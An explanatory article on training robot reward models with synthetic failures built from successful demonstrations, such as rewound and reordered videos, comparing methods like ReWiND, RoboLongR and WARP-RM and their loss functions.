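# Synthetic failures made from successful demonstrations for training robot reward models

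## Why does a robot's reward model need examples of failure?

In robotics, a reward model is a learned function that takes a video of a robot and an instruction in ordinary language, and scores how well the robot is carrying out the instruction. Many reward models give each frame of the video its own score. Before such models existed, engineers wrote a scoring rule by hand for each task, or a person watched and scored every attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes handwritten rules as brittle and human scoring as labour-intensive. Both also have to be redone for every new task. A reward model that reads the instruction could in principle score tasks for which nobody has written a rule.

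A policy is the program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes. A rollout is one recorded execution by a policy, successful or not. A demonstration is also a recorded execution, but a human operator usually steers the robot, and people who later use the recording assume it shows a success. When a score is needed while the robot is still moving, as it often is, the model bases it on the frames recorded so far, called the prefix.

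### What the scores are for

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy attempts the task, the reward model scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average total score. The reward model therefore defines what the policy learns to do.

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a second use for the reward model that leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates several possible actions, the reward model scores the expected outcome of each, and the robot executes the action with the highest score.

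Researchers can also use scores to filter training data. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 episodes on each of six simulated two-armed tasks, using a policy that succeeded about half the time. A new policy trained only on the episodes whose scores rose steadily did better than one trained on all the episodes.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that selection and filtering only require a reward model to rank executions correctly. Reinforcement learning requires more than a correct ranking, because the policy is optimized against the score and tends to learn behaviour that the score overrates.

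### Ten frames of a cup and a drawer

A recording of a robot putting a cup in a drawer might be cut down to ten frames. Training a reward model on it requires a target value for each frame. This value, called the progress target, is usually the frame number divided by the length of the video, t/T.

| Frames | What the robot does | Progress targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opens the drawer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
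| 4–7 | Places the cup | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 8–10 | Closes the drawer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |

The formula t/T is attractive because nobody has to watch the recordings to apply it, so it can label a million as easily as one. But it assumes that the robot succeeded and made progress at an even pace.

The second assumption is slightly wrong even for successes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, noticed that operators sometimes let the recording run on after the task is over, so they inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ends. If our robot had shut the drawer by frame 8 and then sat idle, that frame would get a target of 0.8 even though the task was finished. This error is small and fixable, but the assumption of success causes more trouble.

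### A scorer that only counts

Suppose we fit the model by squared error. At each frame, we take the difference between the model's score and the progress target and square it, then add up the results. Training reduces this sum toward zero.

A scorer could ignore both the pictures and the instruction and output the frame number divided by ten. Its error would be zero on the cup recording and on every other successful ten-frame recording, whatever the task. The training data provide no other standard for judging it.

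If the scorer is given a ten-frame video of a robot waving its arm in the air, the scores climb from 0.1 to 1.0, just as they did for the cup. The ten scores add up to 5.5 in both cases, so a policy learning from them gets no extra reward for going near the drawer. Candidate actions of equal length all tie, and a filter based on the scores keeps the waving along with everything else. The scorer would also give the cup recording 1.0 under the instruction "take the cup out of the drawer", because it doesn't use the instruction.

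A scorer that counts frames must know a recording's length to fit it exactly, and real recordings differ in length. Preprocessing often removes this difference by bringing videos to a common length (Ma and colleagues sampled 30 frames from each). Where it doesn't, the scorer can still fit the recordings approximately from a rough count.

When a dataset contains only successful demonstrations, late frames always have high target scores. A reward model that only tracks elapsed time can therefore score these frames the same way as one that tracks progress on the task, and training doesn't penalize a model for relying on time, which is easier to learn. A model trained on real images may well learn something about cups and drawers anyway.

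There is evidence that models can readily estimate progress from the order of the frames instead of judging what the robot has done. Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model (a large network trained on images and text), to estimate the percentage of a task completed at each frame. When the frames were in their natural order, the model tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever the quality of the execution, and the results for failed and successful episodes looked much the same. When they shuffled all the frames except the first, which removed the cue, the results for the two groups differed. The experiment cannot show that success-only training causes the problem, because the model had not been trained on robot progress. Ma and colleagues suspect that the tendency came from the ordered videos in its general training.

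### Measuring order

Much of the evidence on reward models consists of rank correlations, usually Spearman's, which ranks the numbers in each of two lists and measures how well the ranks agree. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For example, a model that gives 0.1 to a failed rollout, 0.5 to a near-success and 0.9 to a success has a rank correlation of 1 with the true order, and swapping the two higher scores would lower it to 0.5 (adapted from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *ReWiND*).

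The result depends heavily on which lists go into the calculation. Many researchers compare the scores within a successful demonstration with the order of its frames. The elapsed-time scorer always gets a 1 on this test because its scores rise with every frame. A harder test compares scores across rollouts of different quality. The elapsed-time scorer can't rank these rollouts because it gives them all the same final score.

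Testing reward models only on demonstrations can favor one that is worse at scoring a policy, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. Their reward model, which trains partly on rewound videos, is a transformer, a type of network that needs an added code to mark where each frame sits in a sequence. They attach a code only to the first frame because, they warn, the model can "cheat" by reading progress off the codes if every frame has one. When they put codes on all the frames, the model's correlation with frame order on unseen demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its correlation with the true ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

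The survey by Liang and colleagues included elapsed time as a control in a comparison of 27 evaluators on real-robot videos. On successful executions, the control's correlation with time was 1.000 by definition, higher than that of any actual model. It scored zero both at ranking executions by how complete the task was at the end and at detecting lost progress.

### Why failures are hard to come by

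The obvious fix is to add recordings of failure to the training data. A single video of a robot waving its arm, with a target of zero at every frame, would give the elapsed-time scorer a large error. Adding failures would also make the training data more like what the reward model has to score in use, since a policy that is still learning fails often. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on successes may give those failures high rewards.

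But robot failures are hard to collect. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers quickly and without breaking anything, while a robot fails slowly and can cause damage. Tian and colleagues name wall-clock time and hardware safety as the two limits on collecting robot failures at scale. The only generally reliable way to find out what a sequence of actions will do is still to run it on a physical robot, and afterwards someone may have to reset the scene and check the gripper. Human operators can also fail on purpose, but Zhang and colleagues consider this a heavy burden on the people who collect demonstrations. It also adds no failures to existing datasets.

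Failures also happen unintentionally, but people tend to discard them, mainly because of imitation learning. In this method, the dominant way to train robot policies, the policy learns to copy the actions in demonstrations, so a fumbled grasp in the training set would teach it to fumble. Discarding failures is sensible for imitation learning, but it leaves anyone who later wants to train a reward model with a collection of successes.

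A failed recording that is kept still needs a label. Suppose our robot opens the drawer, lifts the cup and drops it on the floor at frame 6. The right progress target for frame 7 is unclear. It could be 0.3, because the drawer is open, or zero, if the cup has rolled out of reach. The formula t/T gives 0.7, which is plainly wrong. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues describe progress labels for failed attempts as costly to annotate and ill-defined, since progress may rise and fall during an attempt.

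### The standard corpus

Most work on general-purpose reward models uses data at some point from *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a public collection that combines 60 existing datasets from 34 research laboratories in a common format. It holds more than a million real-robot recordings from 22 types of robot, covering 527 skills, mostly variations on picking something up and putting it down. Most of the recordings show the task done well, which was not a problem for the collection's original purpose of training policies that work across different robots.

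The shortage of failures in the collection is a problem for reward models. Lee and colleagues call the collection "success-heavy", and when they built their own dataset, they gave every episode they took from it the top mark, 5 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues also treat the roughly 356,000 recordings they selected from it as successful.

A collection made up mostly of successes still contains some failures. Ma and colleagues used their shuffled-frame method to rank the component datasets by how well the predicted progress matched the order of the frames. RT-1, a set of human-operated demonstrations, averaged 0.74. Two datasets that robots collected autonomously scored much lower, with QT-Opt averaging 0.19 and RoboNet −0.85. Ma and colleagues attributed these low scores to a large number of poor executions. Low scores can have other causes, though. DROID, a large set of household recordings,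 averaged about zero, and many of its low-scoring videos had bad camera angles. A researcher who applies t/T to the whole collection will therefore mislabel the failures in it. These failures are also of little use as negative examples, because without labels nobody knows which recordings they are.

Some newer collections keep recordings of failed attempts. The survey by Liang and colleagues mentions RoboMIND, which includes about 5,000 failed human-operated attempts annotated with their causes. This is an improvement, but 5,000 is still few compared with a million recordings.

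### Making failures out of successes

The alternative is to manufacture the missing examples. A synthetic negative is a failure-like training example made from a successful demonstration. It needs no naturally occurring accident, and whoever makes it knows what they changed, which usually settles the label as well. There are four main ways to do it, and the cup recording can serve for all of them:

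- Run the video backward. After frame 7, show frames 6, 5 and 4, and the cup appears to come back out of the drawer.
- Reorder it. Put frames 8–10 ahead of frames 4–7, and the drawer closes before the cup has gone in.
- Change the instruction or the endpoint. The same ten frames are a failure if the instruction was "put the cup on the shelf", and a recording that stops at frame 5 shows an unfinished job.
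- Disturb the actions. Open the gripper too early during frames 4–7 and the cup falls. This takes a fresh execution, often in a simulator, whereas the other methods need only the existing recording.

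## How does rewinding a successful video produce a failure?

A video of a robot picking up a cup, played backward, looks much like a video of a robot letting go of one. Zhang and colleagues use this resemblance in ReWiND, their system for teaching robots new tasks from a few demonstrations. They play a demonstration forward to some frame and then backward for a while, and train the reward model to lower its score during the backward part.

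### Building the clip

The procedure randomly picks a split frame i, where forward playback stops, and a number k of frames to play in reverse. The new clip shows frames 1 to i, then frames i−1, i−2 and so on down to i−k. It leaves out everything after frame i.

Each frame keeps the progress target it had in the original demonstration, so the first reversed frame gets (i−1)/T, the second (i−2)/T, and so on. T is still the length of the original demonstration, not of the clip. With i = 6 and k = 3, the ten-frame cup recording becomes a nine-frame clip:

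| Position in clip | Source frame | What the clip shows | Target | Score from counting frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1–3 | The drawer opens | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 4–6 | 4–6 | The cup moves into the drawer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 7 | 5 | The cup moves back out | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4 | The cup moves further out | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 | The drawer stands open, without the cup | 0.3 | 0.9 |

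The last column is for the elapsed-time scorer, which fitted the original recording perfectly. On the rewound clip, its scores are too high by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the last three frames. A scorer that uses the cup's position avoids these errors, because frame 5 has a target of 0.5 both times it appears. After rewinding, the target can still be predicted from the picture but no longer from elapsed time.

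Every frame of a rewound clip comes from a successful demonstration, so rewinding can't produce unrelated behaviour, such as a robot waving its arm in the air. Zhang and colleagues handle such behaviour separately, by pairing some videos with the wrong instruction and setting all the targets for those videos to zero.

During training, Zhang and colleagues reduce each video to 16 frames and rewind 80% of the videos. In a tenth of the rewound clips, they rewind only the last three frames, to imitate rollouts that nearly succeed. For our robot, such a clip would show the drawer closing and then sliding open again. They chose these proportions in small early trials and did not tune them extensively.

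### The network that scores the clip

ReWiND assumes only 15 to 20 tasks from the robot's own surroundings, with about five demonstrations of each. This is too little data to train a large vision network, so most of the network is pretrained. The DINOv2 encoder turns each image into a list of 768 numbers, and MiniLM, a small language model, turns the instruction into a list of 384. Both encoders are frozen (training doesn't change them), so only the four-layer transformer on top of them and the small parts that connect it to its inputs and outputs learn about progress.

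Zhang and colleagues froze the encoders because, in early experiments, adjusting them sometimes made the model worse on new tasks. However, frozen encoders may miss details that matter to robots and that their original training never covered. The model's scores followed progress poorly in one successful demonstration, where two arms picked up a sponge, passed it over and scrubbed a plate. They suspect the poor scores came from the sponge being hidden from view, the camera angle and a lack of two-armed recordings in their Open X-Embodiment selection.

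The transformer also needs some information about order to distinguish actions such as pushing and pulling, which can consist of the same pictures in opposite orders. The first frame's position code provides this by marking where the video starts, without revealing how far along the later frames are.

Even with a single code, the network might recover a rough count of the frames. Each score uses only the frames up to that point, so the marked frame is one of two at the second frame and one of ten at the tenth. Rewinding makes this count much less useful for predicting the target.

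### Testing the scores on failed rollouts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps with failures that aren't synthetic, using Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does short tabletop tasks. They trained the reward model on 20 tasks, with five demonstrations each, and tested it on 17 others. The test tasks looked similar to the training tasks but needed different motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it.

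For each test task, they trained a separate policy from scratch and saved rollouts from various points in its training. They chose two failures, two near-successes and two successes per task. They then ranked the three groups by average score and computed the rank correlation with the true order.

Removing rewinding cut the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. If each swap of neighbouring groups lowers a task's correlation by 0.5, the drop is equivalent to about nine more swaps over the 17 tasks. The average gap between the scores of neighbouring groups also shrank, from 0.41 to 0.27.

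Rewinding also improved the scores on successes. On unseen demonstrations, their correlation with frame order was 0.79 with rewinding and 0.69 without it. On the training demonstrations it was 1.00 either way, so the difference would not have shown up in a check on the training data alone.

The rollout correlation also depended on other parts of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reworded instructions that a language model had written for each task, the correlation fell to 0.62, nearly as far as it fell without rewinding. When they removed the 100 Meta-World demonstrations and kept only the Open X-Embodiment recordings, it fell to 0.18, although they still rewound those recordings. Rewinding seems to help when the training videos show the right surroundings, but it doesn't make up for their absence.

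### Training policies with the scores

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward model to train policies on eight of the 17 unseen tasks, chosen because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them. They first trained the policy on demonstrations scored by the reward model, then let it practise each new task for 100,000 steps. They repeated this with three random seeds. The interquartile mean success rate (the average of the middle half of the results) was 79%.

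The best alternative, Video-Language Critic, reached about 40%. This earlier method trains a model to score later frames higher than earlier ones, and Zhang and colleagues gave it the same demonstrations. It had ranked rollouts on the 17 tasks worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.18. LIV, an image-based reward model that they had adjusted to the demonstrations, reached 0.47 on the ranking test but trained worse policies. The ranking test is therefore an unreliable guide to which reward model will train the better policy. Because the ablations measured only scores, how much of the 79% depends on rewinding is an open question.

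On real hardware, a pair of low-cost Koch arms were trained on five tasks for about an hour. Average success rose from 12% to 68%, compared with 8% to 10% using Video-Language Critic. Two of the tasks, separating two cups and folding a towel, resembled the training data. The other three introduced clutter, a new spatial arrangement, or unfamiliar wording ("fruit-colored object").

To train a policy, ReWiND needs a signal that the task has succeeded as well as the reward model's scores. In the experiments, this signal is assumed to come from a human supervisor, since someone has to reset the scene after each attempt anyway. Success earns the policy a bonus of 200 points in simulation and 125 on the real robot. A frame's score is normally at most 1 and a simulated episode lasts at most 128 steps, so the simulated bonus is larger than the sum of the reward model's scores over an episode.

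The bonus alone cannot explain the result. Policies that practised with the bonus but no learned score had success rates near zero, and policies that practised with the competing reward models received the same bonus. The learned score probably helps most early on, by guiding the policy toward successes it would otherwise rarely reach.

Zhang and colleagues considered replacing the supervisor with a threshold on the model's own score. They found this ineffective because the range of scores differs between unseen tasks. A score of 0.8 might mean that one task is finished but another is not.

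### Pauses, changes of speed and pairs of frames

A ReWiND clip reverses once and then ends, so it never shows a robot that stops without losing progress, or one that loses progress and then recovers. Policy rollouts and recordings of human operators contain plenty of both.

In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also train on labels for pauses. They take chunks of a demonstration labelled with t/T and keep, repeat or reverse the frames, according to the survey by Liang and colleagues. If the cup recording held frame 5 for three frames, the robot would appear to stall and the target would stay at 0.5. The elapsed-time scorer would be wrong here too, because its score would keep rising.

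Wang and colleagues also changed the underlying network. Because vision-language models train mostly on still or widely spaced images, they started from a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop. To test their reward model, they collected 800 imperfect executions and had people label the frames. They report the best results to date on both this collection and expert demonstrations. Because they introduced the new network and the new labels together, these results don't show how much the repeated and reversed frames contributed.

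Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, object to the target t/T itself, because two operators can be at very different stages of a task halfway through their recordings if one of them paused or fumbled a grasp. They instead train their model to predict how far the video has moved since the start of a short window. They vary the playback speed smoothly within the window and reverse the direction at random points. Windows average one reversal, and about a quarter have two or more, so the training data include recoveries as well as setbacks.

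Suppose a six-frame window visits frames 2, 3, 5, 7, 6 and 5 of the cup recording. At normal speed, the window would advance by five frames, so we divide each displacement from frame 2 by five. The targets are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying the change between consecutive targets by five gives progress speeds of 1, 2, 2, −1 and −1. After training, a predicted speed near 1 means the robot is working at the pace of a typical demonstration, a speed near 0 means it has stalled, and a negative speed means it is undoing its work.

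Yu and colleagues use these values to choose which moments of a demonstration a policy should copy. In one experiment, two robot arms had to take a crumpled T-shirt from a bin and fold it. A policy that copied every demonstration of up to 90 seconds succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. Another succeeded in 19 of 20 by copying only the moments with faster than normal progress, about a third of the data, and giving the fastest ones the most weight.

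They also compared ways of choosing data for a simulated task, putting bottles in a bin. Policies trained on the same share of the data placed 290 bottles an hour when the moments were selected with WARP-RM, 231 with ReWiND's score, and 230 at random. ReWiND's poor result is weak evidence against rewinding, since WARP-RM also gets all its examples of negative progress from reversed playback. The difference more likely comes from the relative targets and varied speeds. Zhang and colleagues also designed ReWiND to score a policy's attempts, not to find the best moments within successful demonstrations.

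A third variant, *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), uses pairs of frames instead of clips. It trains the network to predict the signed distance (v−u)/(T−1) between two frames, u and v, from a demonstration. For frames 4 and 7 of the cup recording, the distance is 3/9, or about 0.33, and reversing their order makes it −0.33. Half the possible pairs run backward, so every demonstration supplies negative examples without any editing. The sampling favours frames that are close together, because the reward for each step of a rollout is the predicted distance between one frame and the next.

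Negative rewards also stop a robot from accumulating reward by repeatedly pushing the cup into the drawer and pulling it out, because the positive and negative rewards cancel. A model that can only output values from 0 to 1 can't subtract reward when the cup comes out.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on policies, which the ReWiND ablations did not. They used ten Meta-World tasks with 100 demonstrations each, and a success signal in addition to the learned reward. The full method beat the other learned rewards on nine of the ten tasks. Without the backward pairs, success dropped sharply on basketball and pushing an object with a stick, two tasks in which failed grasps are common, because the model scored failed grasps as partial successes. This is good evidence that negative examples made from successes can improve a policy, though the method used pairs of still frames rather than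 rewound videos.

Pairs of frames can be ambiguous, because a robot reaching for a drawer at the start of a task can look the same as one withdrawing its hand at the end. Liu and colleagues give an example in which these moments are four steps and one step from the goal. A model that sees single frames will predict the average, 2.5, for both. They suggest adding earlier frames to the input, which ReWiND already does by using the whole prefix.

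A reward model for our cup task needs this history even more if it trains on rewound clips. Frames 1–3 played backward show the drawer closing while the target falls, but frames 8–10 played forward show it closing while the target rises, so the model has to detect whether the cup has gone in.

### A dropped cup falls forward in time

In the rewound clip, the gripper carries the cup out of the drawer, back along the path it took in. A cup that is really dropped leaves the gripper, speeds up as it falls, and may roll under the table. The arm may carry on with its planned motion as though it still held the cup. Liang and colleagues object in their survey that rewinding teaches a model to score backward playback lower, whereas real setbacks unfold forward in time. Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method and call the mismatch a "distribution gap".

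How serious the gap is depends on the task. A drawer that slides open can slide shut again in much the same way. If a video rewinds just after the gripper has closed on a cup, the gripper opens and backs away, which could pass for a failed grasp. Zhang and colleagues use a nearly identical example. The gap is much more serious for pouring, because the rewound water climbs back into the jug.

Even when the reversed motion looks natural, rewound clips differ from real failures in two ways. First, progress is always lost while the arm retraces its path, so a model could learn to associate failure with a retreating arm and miss a cup that falls while the arm advances. Second, the clip always returns to an earlier scene from a successful demonstration, so it can't end with the cup on the floor because the recording never shows it there. TimeRewarder's pairs also have the second difference, but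 they avoid the first because they contain no continuous motion.

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but point out that such clips "won't appear during inference", meaning when the trained model is in use. The scores for these clips should therefore not affect what a policy learns. This is a fair reply to the worry that the model will score impossible videos wrongly.

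Training adjusts one set of parameters for all videos, so whatever the model learns from impossible clips also affects its scores for possible ones, including real failures. If it learns to spot a cup moving in a way that no real cup could, it will fit the training clips well, but that skill won't help when a cup falls normally.

The ranking test on Meta-World rollouts is evidence that the model learns more than how to detect reversed video, because those failures came from a policy and ran forward in time. But the test compares averages over whole groups of rollouts. A robot that never gets near the goal will have a low average even if its score never falls, so the model can pass without recognizing when something goes wrong.

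Some tests directly check whether a model detects that moment, but they can have the same gap. The Cycle-VOC measure in the benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) uses reversed playback to check whether scores respond when progress reverses. Models that use history also get the forward part that came before. A model trained on rewound clips would already have been trained on almost exactly this kind of video, so a high score would not show how it handles a real drop.

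Yu and colleagues ran a more informative check on mistakes that human operators had made while folding T-shirts. Independent annotators had already marked these mistakes in a set of 452 expert recordings. In 23 of 24 cases, WARP-RM gave lower values during the mistake than during an equally long productive stretch of the same recording. In comparisons of single frames, it ranked a frame from a mistake below a productive one 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the robot's speed alone and 68% for the change in the shirt's visible area.

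These mistakes occurred in normal forward playback, so the signal learned from altered playback works on some real errors. But a lower value can also mean that the robot slowed down or stalled, which a model can learn to detect from slowed playback without any reversal. In one recording that WARP-RM had not trained on, though, the value turned strongly negative when a gripper dropped the shirt. Yu and colleagues conclude that the overlap between reversed playback and real setbacks varies by task, and they advise others to check it on their own tasks.

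## Which training objectives turn these contrasts into a reward?

A synthetic negative affects a reward model only through the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A regression loss sets a target score for every frame and grows as the model's scores move away from those targets. A preference loss only compares two executions, and grows when the model ranks them in the wrong order. The same rewound clip can therefore affect the model differently depending on which loss is used.

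### ReWiND's loss in full

Zhang and colleagues use regression with a four-part loss, where each part is a sum of squared errors. In the table, R is the model's score for the prefix ending at a given frame. As before, T is the demonstration's length, i is the split frame, and k is the number of reversed frames.

| Squared error | Range of t | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| (R − t/T)² | 1 to T | A video that matches the instruction |
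| (R − 0)² | 1 to T | A video of another task |
| (R − t/T)² | 1 to i | The forward part of a rewound clip |
| (R − (i−t)/T)² | 1 to k | The reversed part of a rewound clip |

In the bottom row, t counts the reversed frames. The full loss is the sum of the four rows, averaged over the training videos.

On the nine-frame cup clip, the elapsed-time scorer's loss is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56, all from errors in the last three frames. If we pair the original ten-frame recording with an instruction for another task, all ten targets are zero and the scorer's loss is 3.85.

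Zhang and colleagues don't compute all four rows for every video. They rewind 80% of the videos and independently give 20% the wrong instruction, so only 16% are complete successes with the right instruction. But the forward parts of the rewound clips supply many more ordinary progress targets.

They chose fixed targets over relative ones because they consider them more stable to train on. The scores also fall between 0 and 1, so a policy can use them directly as rewards.

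### A shorter formula and what it leaves out

Tian and colleagues, who tested ReWiND against human judgements, summarize its loss in one line:

Σ (rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²

rₜ is the score at frame t of a success, and rₜ⁻ is the score at frame t of a synthetic negative. The second term pulls every score on a negative toward zero. This matches the second row of the table, since a robot doing another task has made no progress on this one.

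The short formula doesn't match the rows for rewound clips. ReWiND gives frame 5 a target of 0.5 even when the cup is moving back out. If the target were zero, a robot that lost a little progress would score the same as one that never started. Taken literally, the formula also assigns zero to frames 1–6 of the clip, which are identical to the start of the successful demonstration.

Tian and colleagues trained their copy of ReWiND with the released code, so their model presumably used the full loss and the formula is only a summary of it.

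They also place ReWiND among "preference-based reward models trained with synthetic negatives". That name fits the training data, which contrast a good execution with a worse one made from it, but not the loss, which is regression. Each score has its own target, and no term compares two videos. Regression therefore fixes the scale of the scores, which a preference loss does not.

### When one prefix has two targets

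Suppose the same prefix occurs several times in the training data, with targets y₁, y₂ and so on. Let the weights w₁, w₂ and so on record how often each target occurs. The model has to give the same score s every time, because its input is the same. Its loss on this prefix is

w₁(s − y₁)² + w₂(s − y₂)² + …

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2w₁(s − y₁) + 2w₂(s − y₂) + …, equals zero. Solving for s gives

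s = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

which is the weighted mean of the targets.

For the cup recording, the prefix ending at frame 5 has a target of 0.5 in the demonstration and, under the short formula, a target of 0 in the rewound clip. With equal weights, the model learns 0.25. If four out of five occurrences come from negatives, it learns 0.1. A larger network or longer training won't help, because these values minimize the loss.

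The damage is also uneven across frames. With equal weights, the model would learn 0.05 to 0.30 for frames 1–6, half the correct values. The forward prefix ending at frame 7 occurs only in the demonstration, so its score would be 0.70, a jump of 0.40 from the previous frame even though the robot had done nothing unusual. Choosing split frames at random would spread out the jump, but the early frames would still lose the most, and a policy that is just starting to learn rarely gets beyond them.

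The remedy is to keep the original targets for the part of the clip that is still valid, as ReWiND does in the third row of its loss. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for stage shuffle, which reorders intact segments of a demonstration. Frames before t*, the position of the first displaced frame, keep their ordinary progress targets, and frames from t* onward get a target of zero. For a cup clip that shows frames 1–3, then 8–10, then 4–7, the targets would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and seven zeros.

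Their training batch contains eight original recordings plus altered copies of some of them, and the loss is

⅛ × [Σ L(original) + Σ L(shuffled) + Σ L(rewound) + 0.5 × Σ L(spliced)]

where each L is the mean squared error over one video. Rewound frames keep the targets of their source frames, as in ReWiND. A splice replaces one stage with the matching stage from another successful demonstration and keeps the original targets, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues also replace t/T with (t/T)² in the first round of training, and with the model's own rescaled predictions in the second.

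Zero targets for a whole video appear again in a later step, while a policy is practising. RoboLongR detects failed attempts whose score rose above 0.65. After three in a row on the same task, it trains the reward model toward zero on every frame of all three. Chen and colleagues warn that this can suppress valid partial progress. Any good opening in those attempts now has a second target of zero, which lowers the weighted mean of its targets.

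### Shortcuts that each label rules out

The weighted mean also applies to different prefixes that the model treats as the same. For example, a scorer that ignores history matches the current frame to a frame of the demonstration and outputs that frame's progress target.

This scorer gives the same score to every prefix that ends in frame 5. That adds no error under ReWiND's labels, because frame 5 has a target of 0.5 whether the cup is going in or coming out. As long as the frames of a demonstration look different from one another, the scorer fits the demonstration and every rewound clip exactly. Rewinding prevents the model from scoring by elapsed time, but it doesn't force the model to use earlier frames.

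A scorer needs some information about earlier frames to fit targets that are set to zero after a reordering. For example, frame 8 has a target of 0.8 in the cup recording and 0 in the reordered clip, where the drawer starts to close before the cup has gone in. A scorer without memory has to give the frame the same score in both clips, and with equal weights its best compromise is 0.4.

The table compares five scorers on four kinds of training video. It assumes that the videos of other tasks show different objects.

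| Scorer | Successes | Other tasks (target 0) | Rewound (source-frame targets) | Reordered (0 from first displaced frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts frames | Fits | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Checks the objects against the instruction, then counts | Fits | Fits | Misses | Misses |
| Checks the objects, then recognizes the current frame | Fits | Fits | Fits | Misses |
| As above, but outputs 0 after any abrupt cut | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
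| Tracks which steps the robot has completed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The fourth scorer shows a risk of using reordered clips. In our reordered clip, the picture jumps from an empty open drawer (frame 3) to one with a cup in it (frame 8). A model could fit the labels just by tracking whether a jump has occurred, without learning that the cup must go in first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shuffles can introduce such cues at the boundaries. Their splices discourage this shortcut because they also contain cuts but keep their targets. However, the cuts in shuffles and splices are not exactly alike, so a model might still tell them apart.

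ReWiND's network receives the whole prefix, so it could use memory even though its labels don't require it. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the network makes little use of memory. They retrained ReWiND on the same recordings as RoboLongR, then used both models to score 180 successful demonstrations that neither had trained on, along with altered copies of each. Rewinding the videos lowered ReWiND's average score by 0.36, but reordering them lowered it by only 0.04. RoboLongR's average score fell by 0.39 and 0.40, respectively.

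A scorer without memory would give a video the same average score after reordering, because the frames are the same. ReWiND came close to this, scoring the correct video above the reordered one in 55% of pairs, compared with 90% for RoboLongR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the zero targets, because RoboLongR also has a recurrent memory module, which carries information from frame to frame, and was trained on the same kind of reordering as the test.

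### Losses that only compare

Regression requires a target value for every frame, and for many failures nobody knows the right value. A preference loss only requires knowing which of two attempts is better, and an attempt that ends with a cup on the floor is plainly worse than a success.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each execution gets a single score, and the probability that A is better than B is

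exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

where A and B stand for the two scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the cup recording scores 2.0 and its rewound copy 0.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If both have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference counts.

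Conflicting labels lead to a compromise here too. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the loss is lowest when A scores log(p/(1−p)) higher than B, or about 1.1 higher when A wins three times out of four. Disagreement between human judges therefore helps show how much better A is. Synthetic pairs don't provide this information, because the original is always labeled better than its rewound copy. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the score gap widens, however small the real difference between the two videos.

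*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which ReWiND outperformed in the policy experiments, uses comparisons both between videos and within them. It starts from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and adds a transformer that takes up to 12 frames and a caption and outputs a score S.

The first part of their loss is contrastive. For each video in a batch, it compares the score for the video's own caption with the scores for all the captions:

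−log [exp(S with own caption) / Σ exp(S with each caption)]

They compute the same quantity for each caption against all the videos and average the two results. With two captions, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The second part is a sequential ranking loss, which applies within a successful video:

α × Σ max(0, S(first t frames) − S(first t+1 frames))

If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between two frames, the penalty is 0.2α. If the score rises or stays the same, the penalty is zero. Alakuijala and colleagues set α to 33, based on accuracy in a separate set of simulated grasping scenes.

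The elapsed-time scorer and a scorer that always outputs the same number both have zero ranking loss, because their scores never fall. The contrastive term has to exclude both, but a model can satisfy much of it by checking which objects are in view. Alakuijala and colleagues noticed that a model can partly match captions to videos by linking the objects named to the objects shown, without judging whether the task succeeded.

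They therefore add failures in similar scenes when they have them. For Meta-World, they collected 2,000 successes and 1,600 failures, and produced the failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. The failure videos have no captions and serve only as extra wrong answers in the contrastive part of the objective. The ranking loss excludes them, so no part of the objective specifies the frame at which a score should fall.

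Alakuijala and colleagues describe failures as fairly easy to collect, which is reasonable for a simulator. Zhang and colleagues, who also worked with real arms, trained their copy of Video-Language Critic on demonstrations alone. It followed frame order in unseen demonstrations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But it ranked policy rollouts worse than chance, perhaps partly because its training included no examples of a robot attempting the right task and failing.

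With the failures included, the method did much better in its original tests. Alakuijala and colleagues trained policies on six Meta-World tasks that the reward model had never seen. Training on each task lasted as long as it took to solve that task with a handwritten reward. Average success was 72% with the learned score and a success signal, and 41% with the success signal alone.

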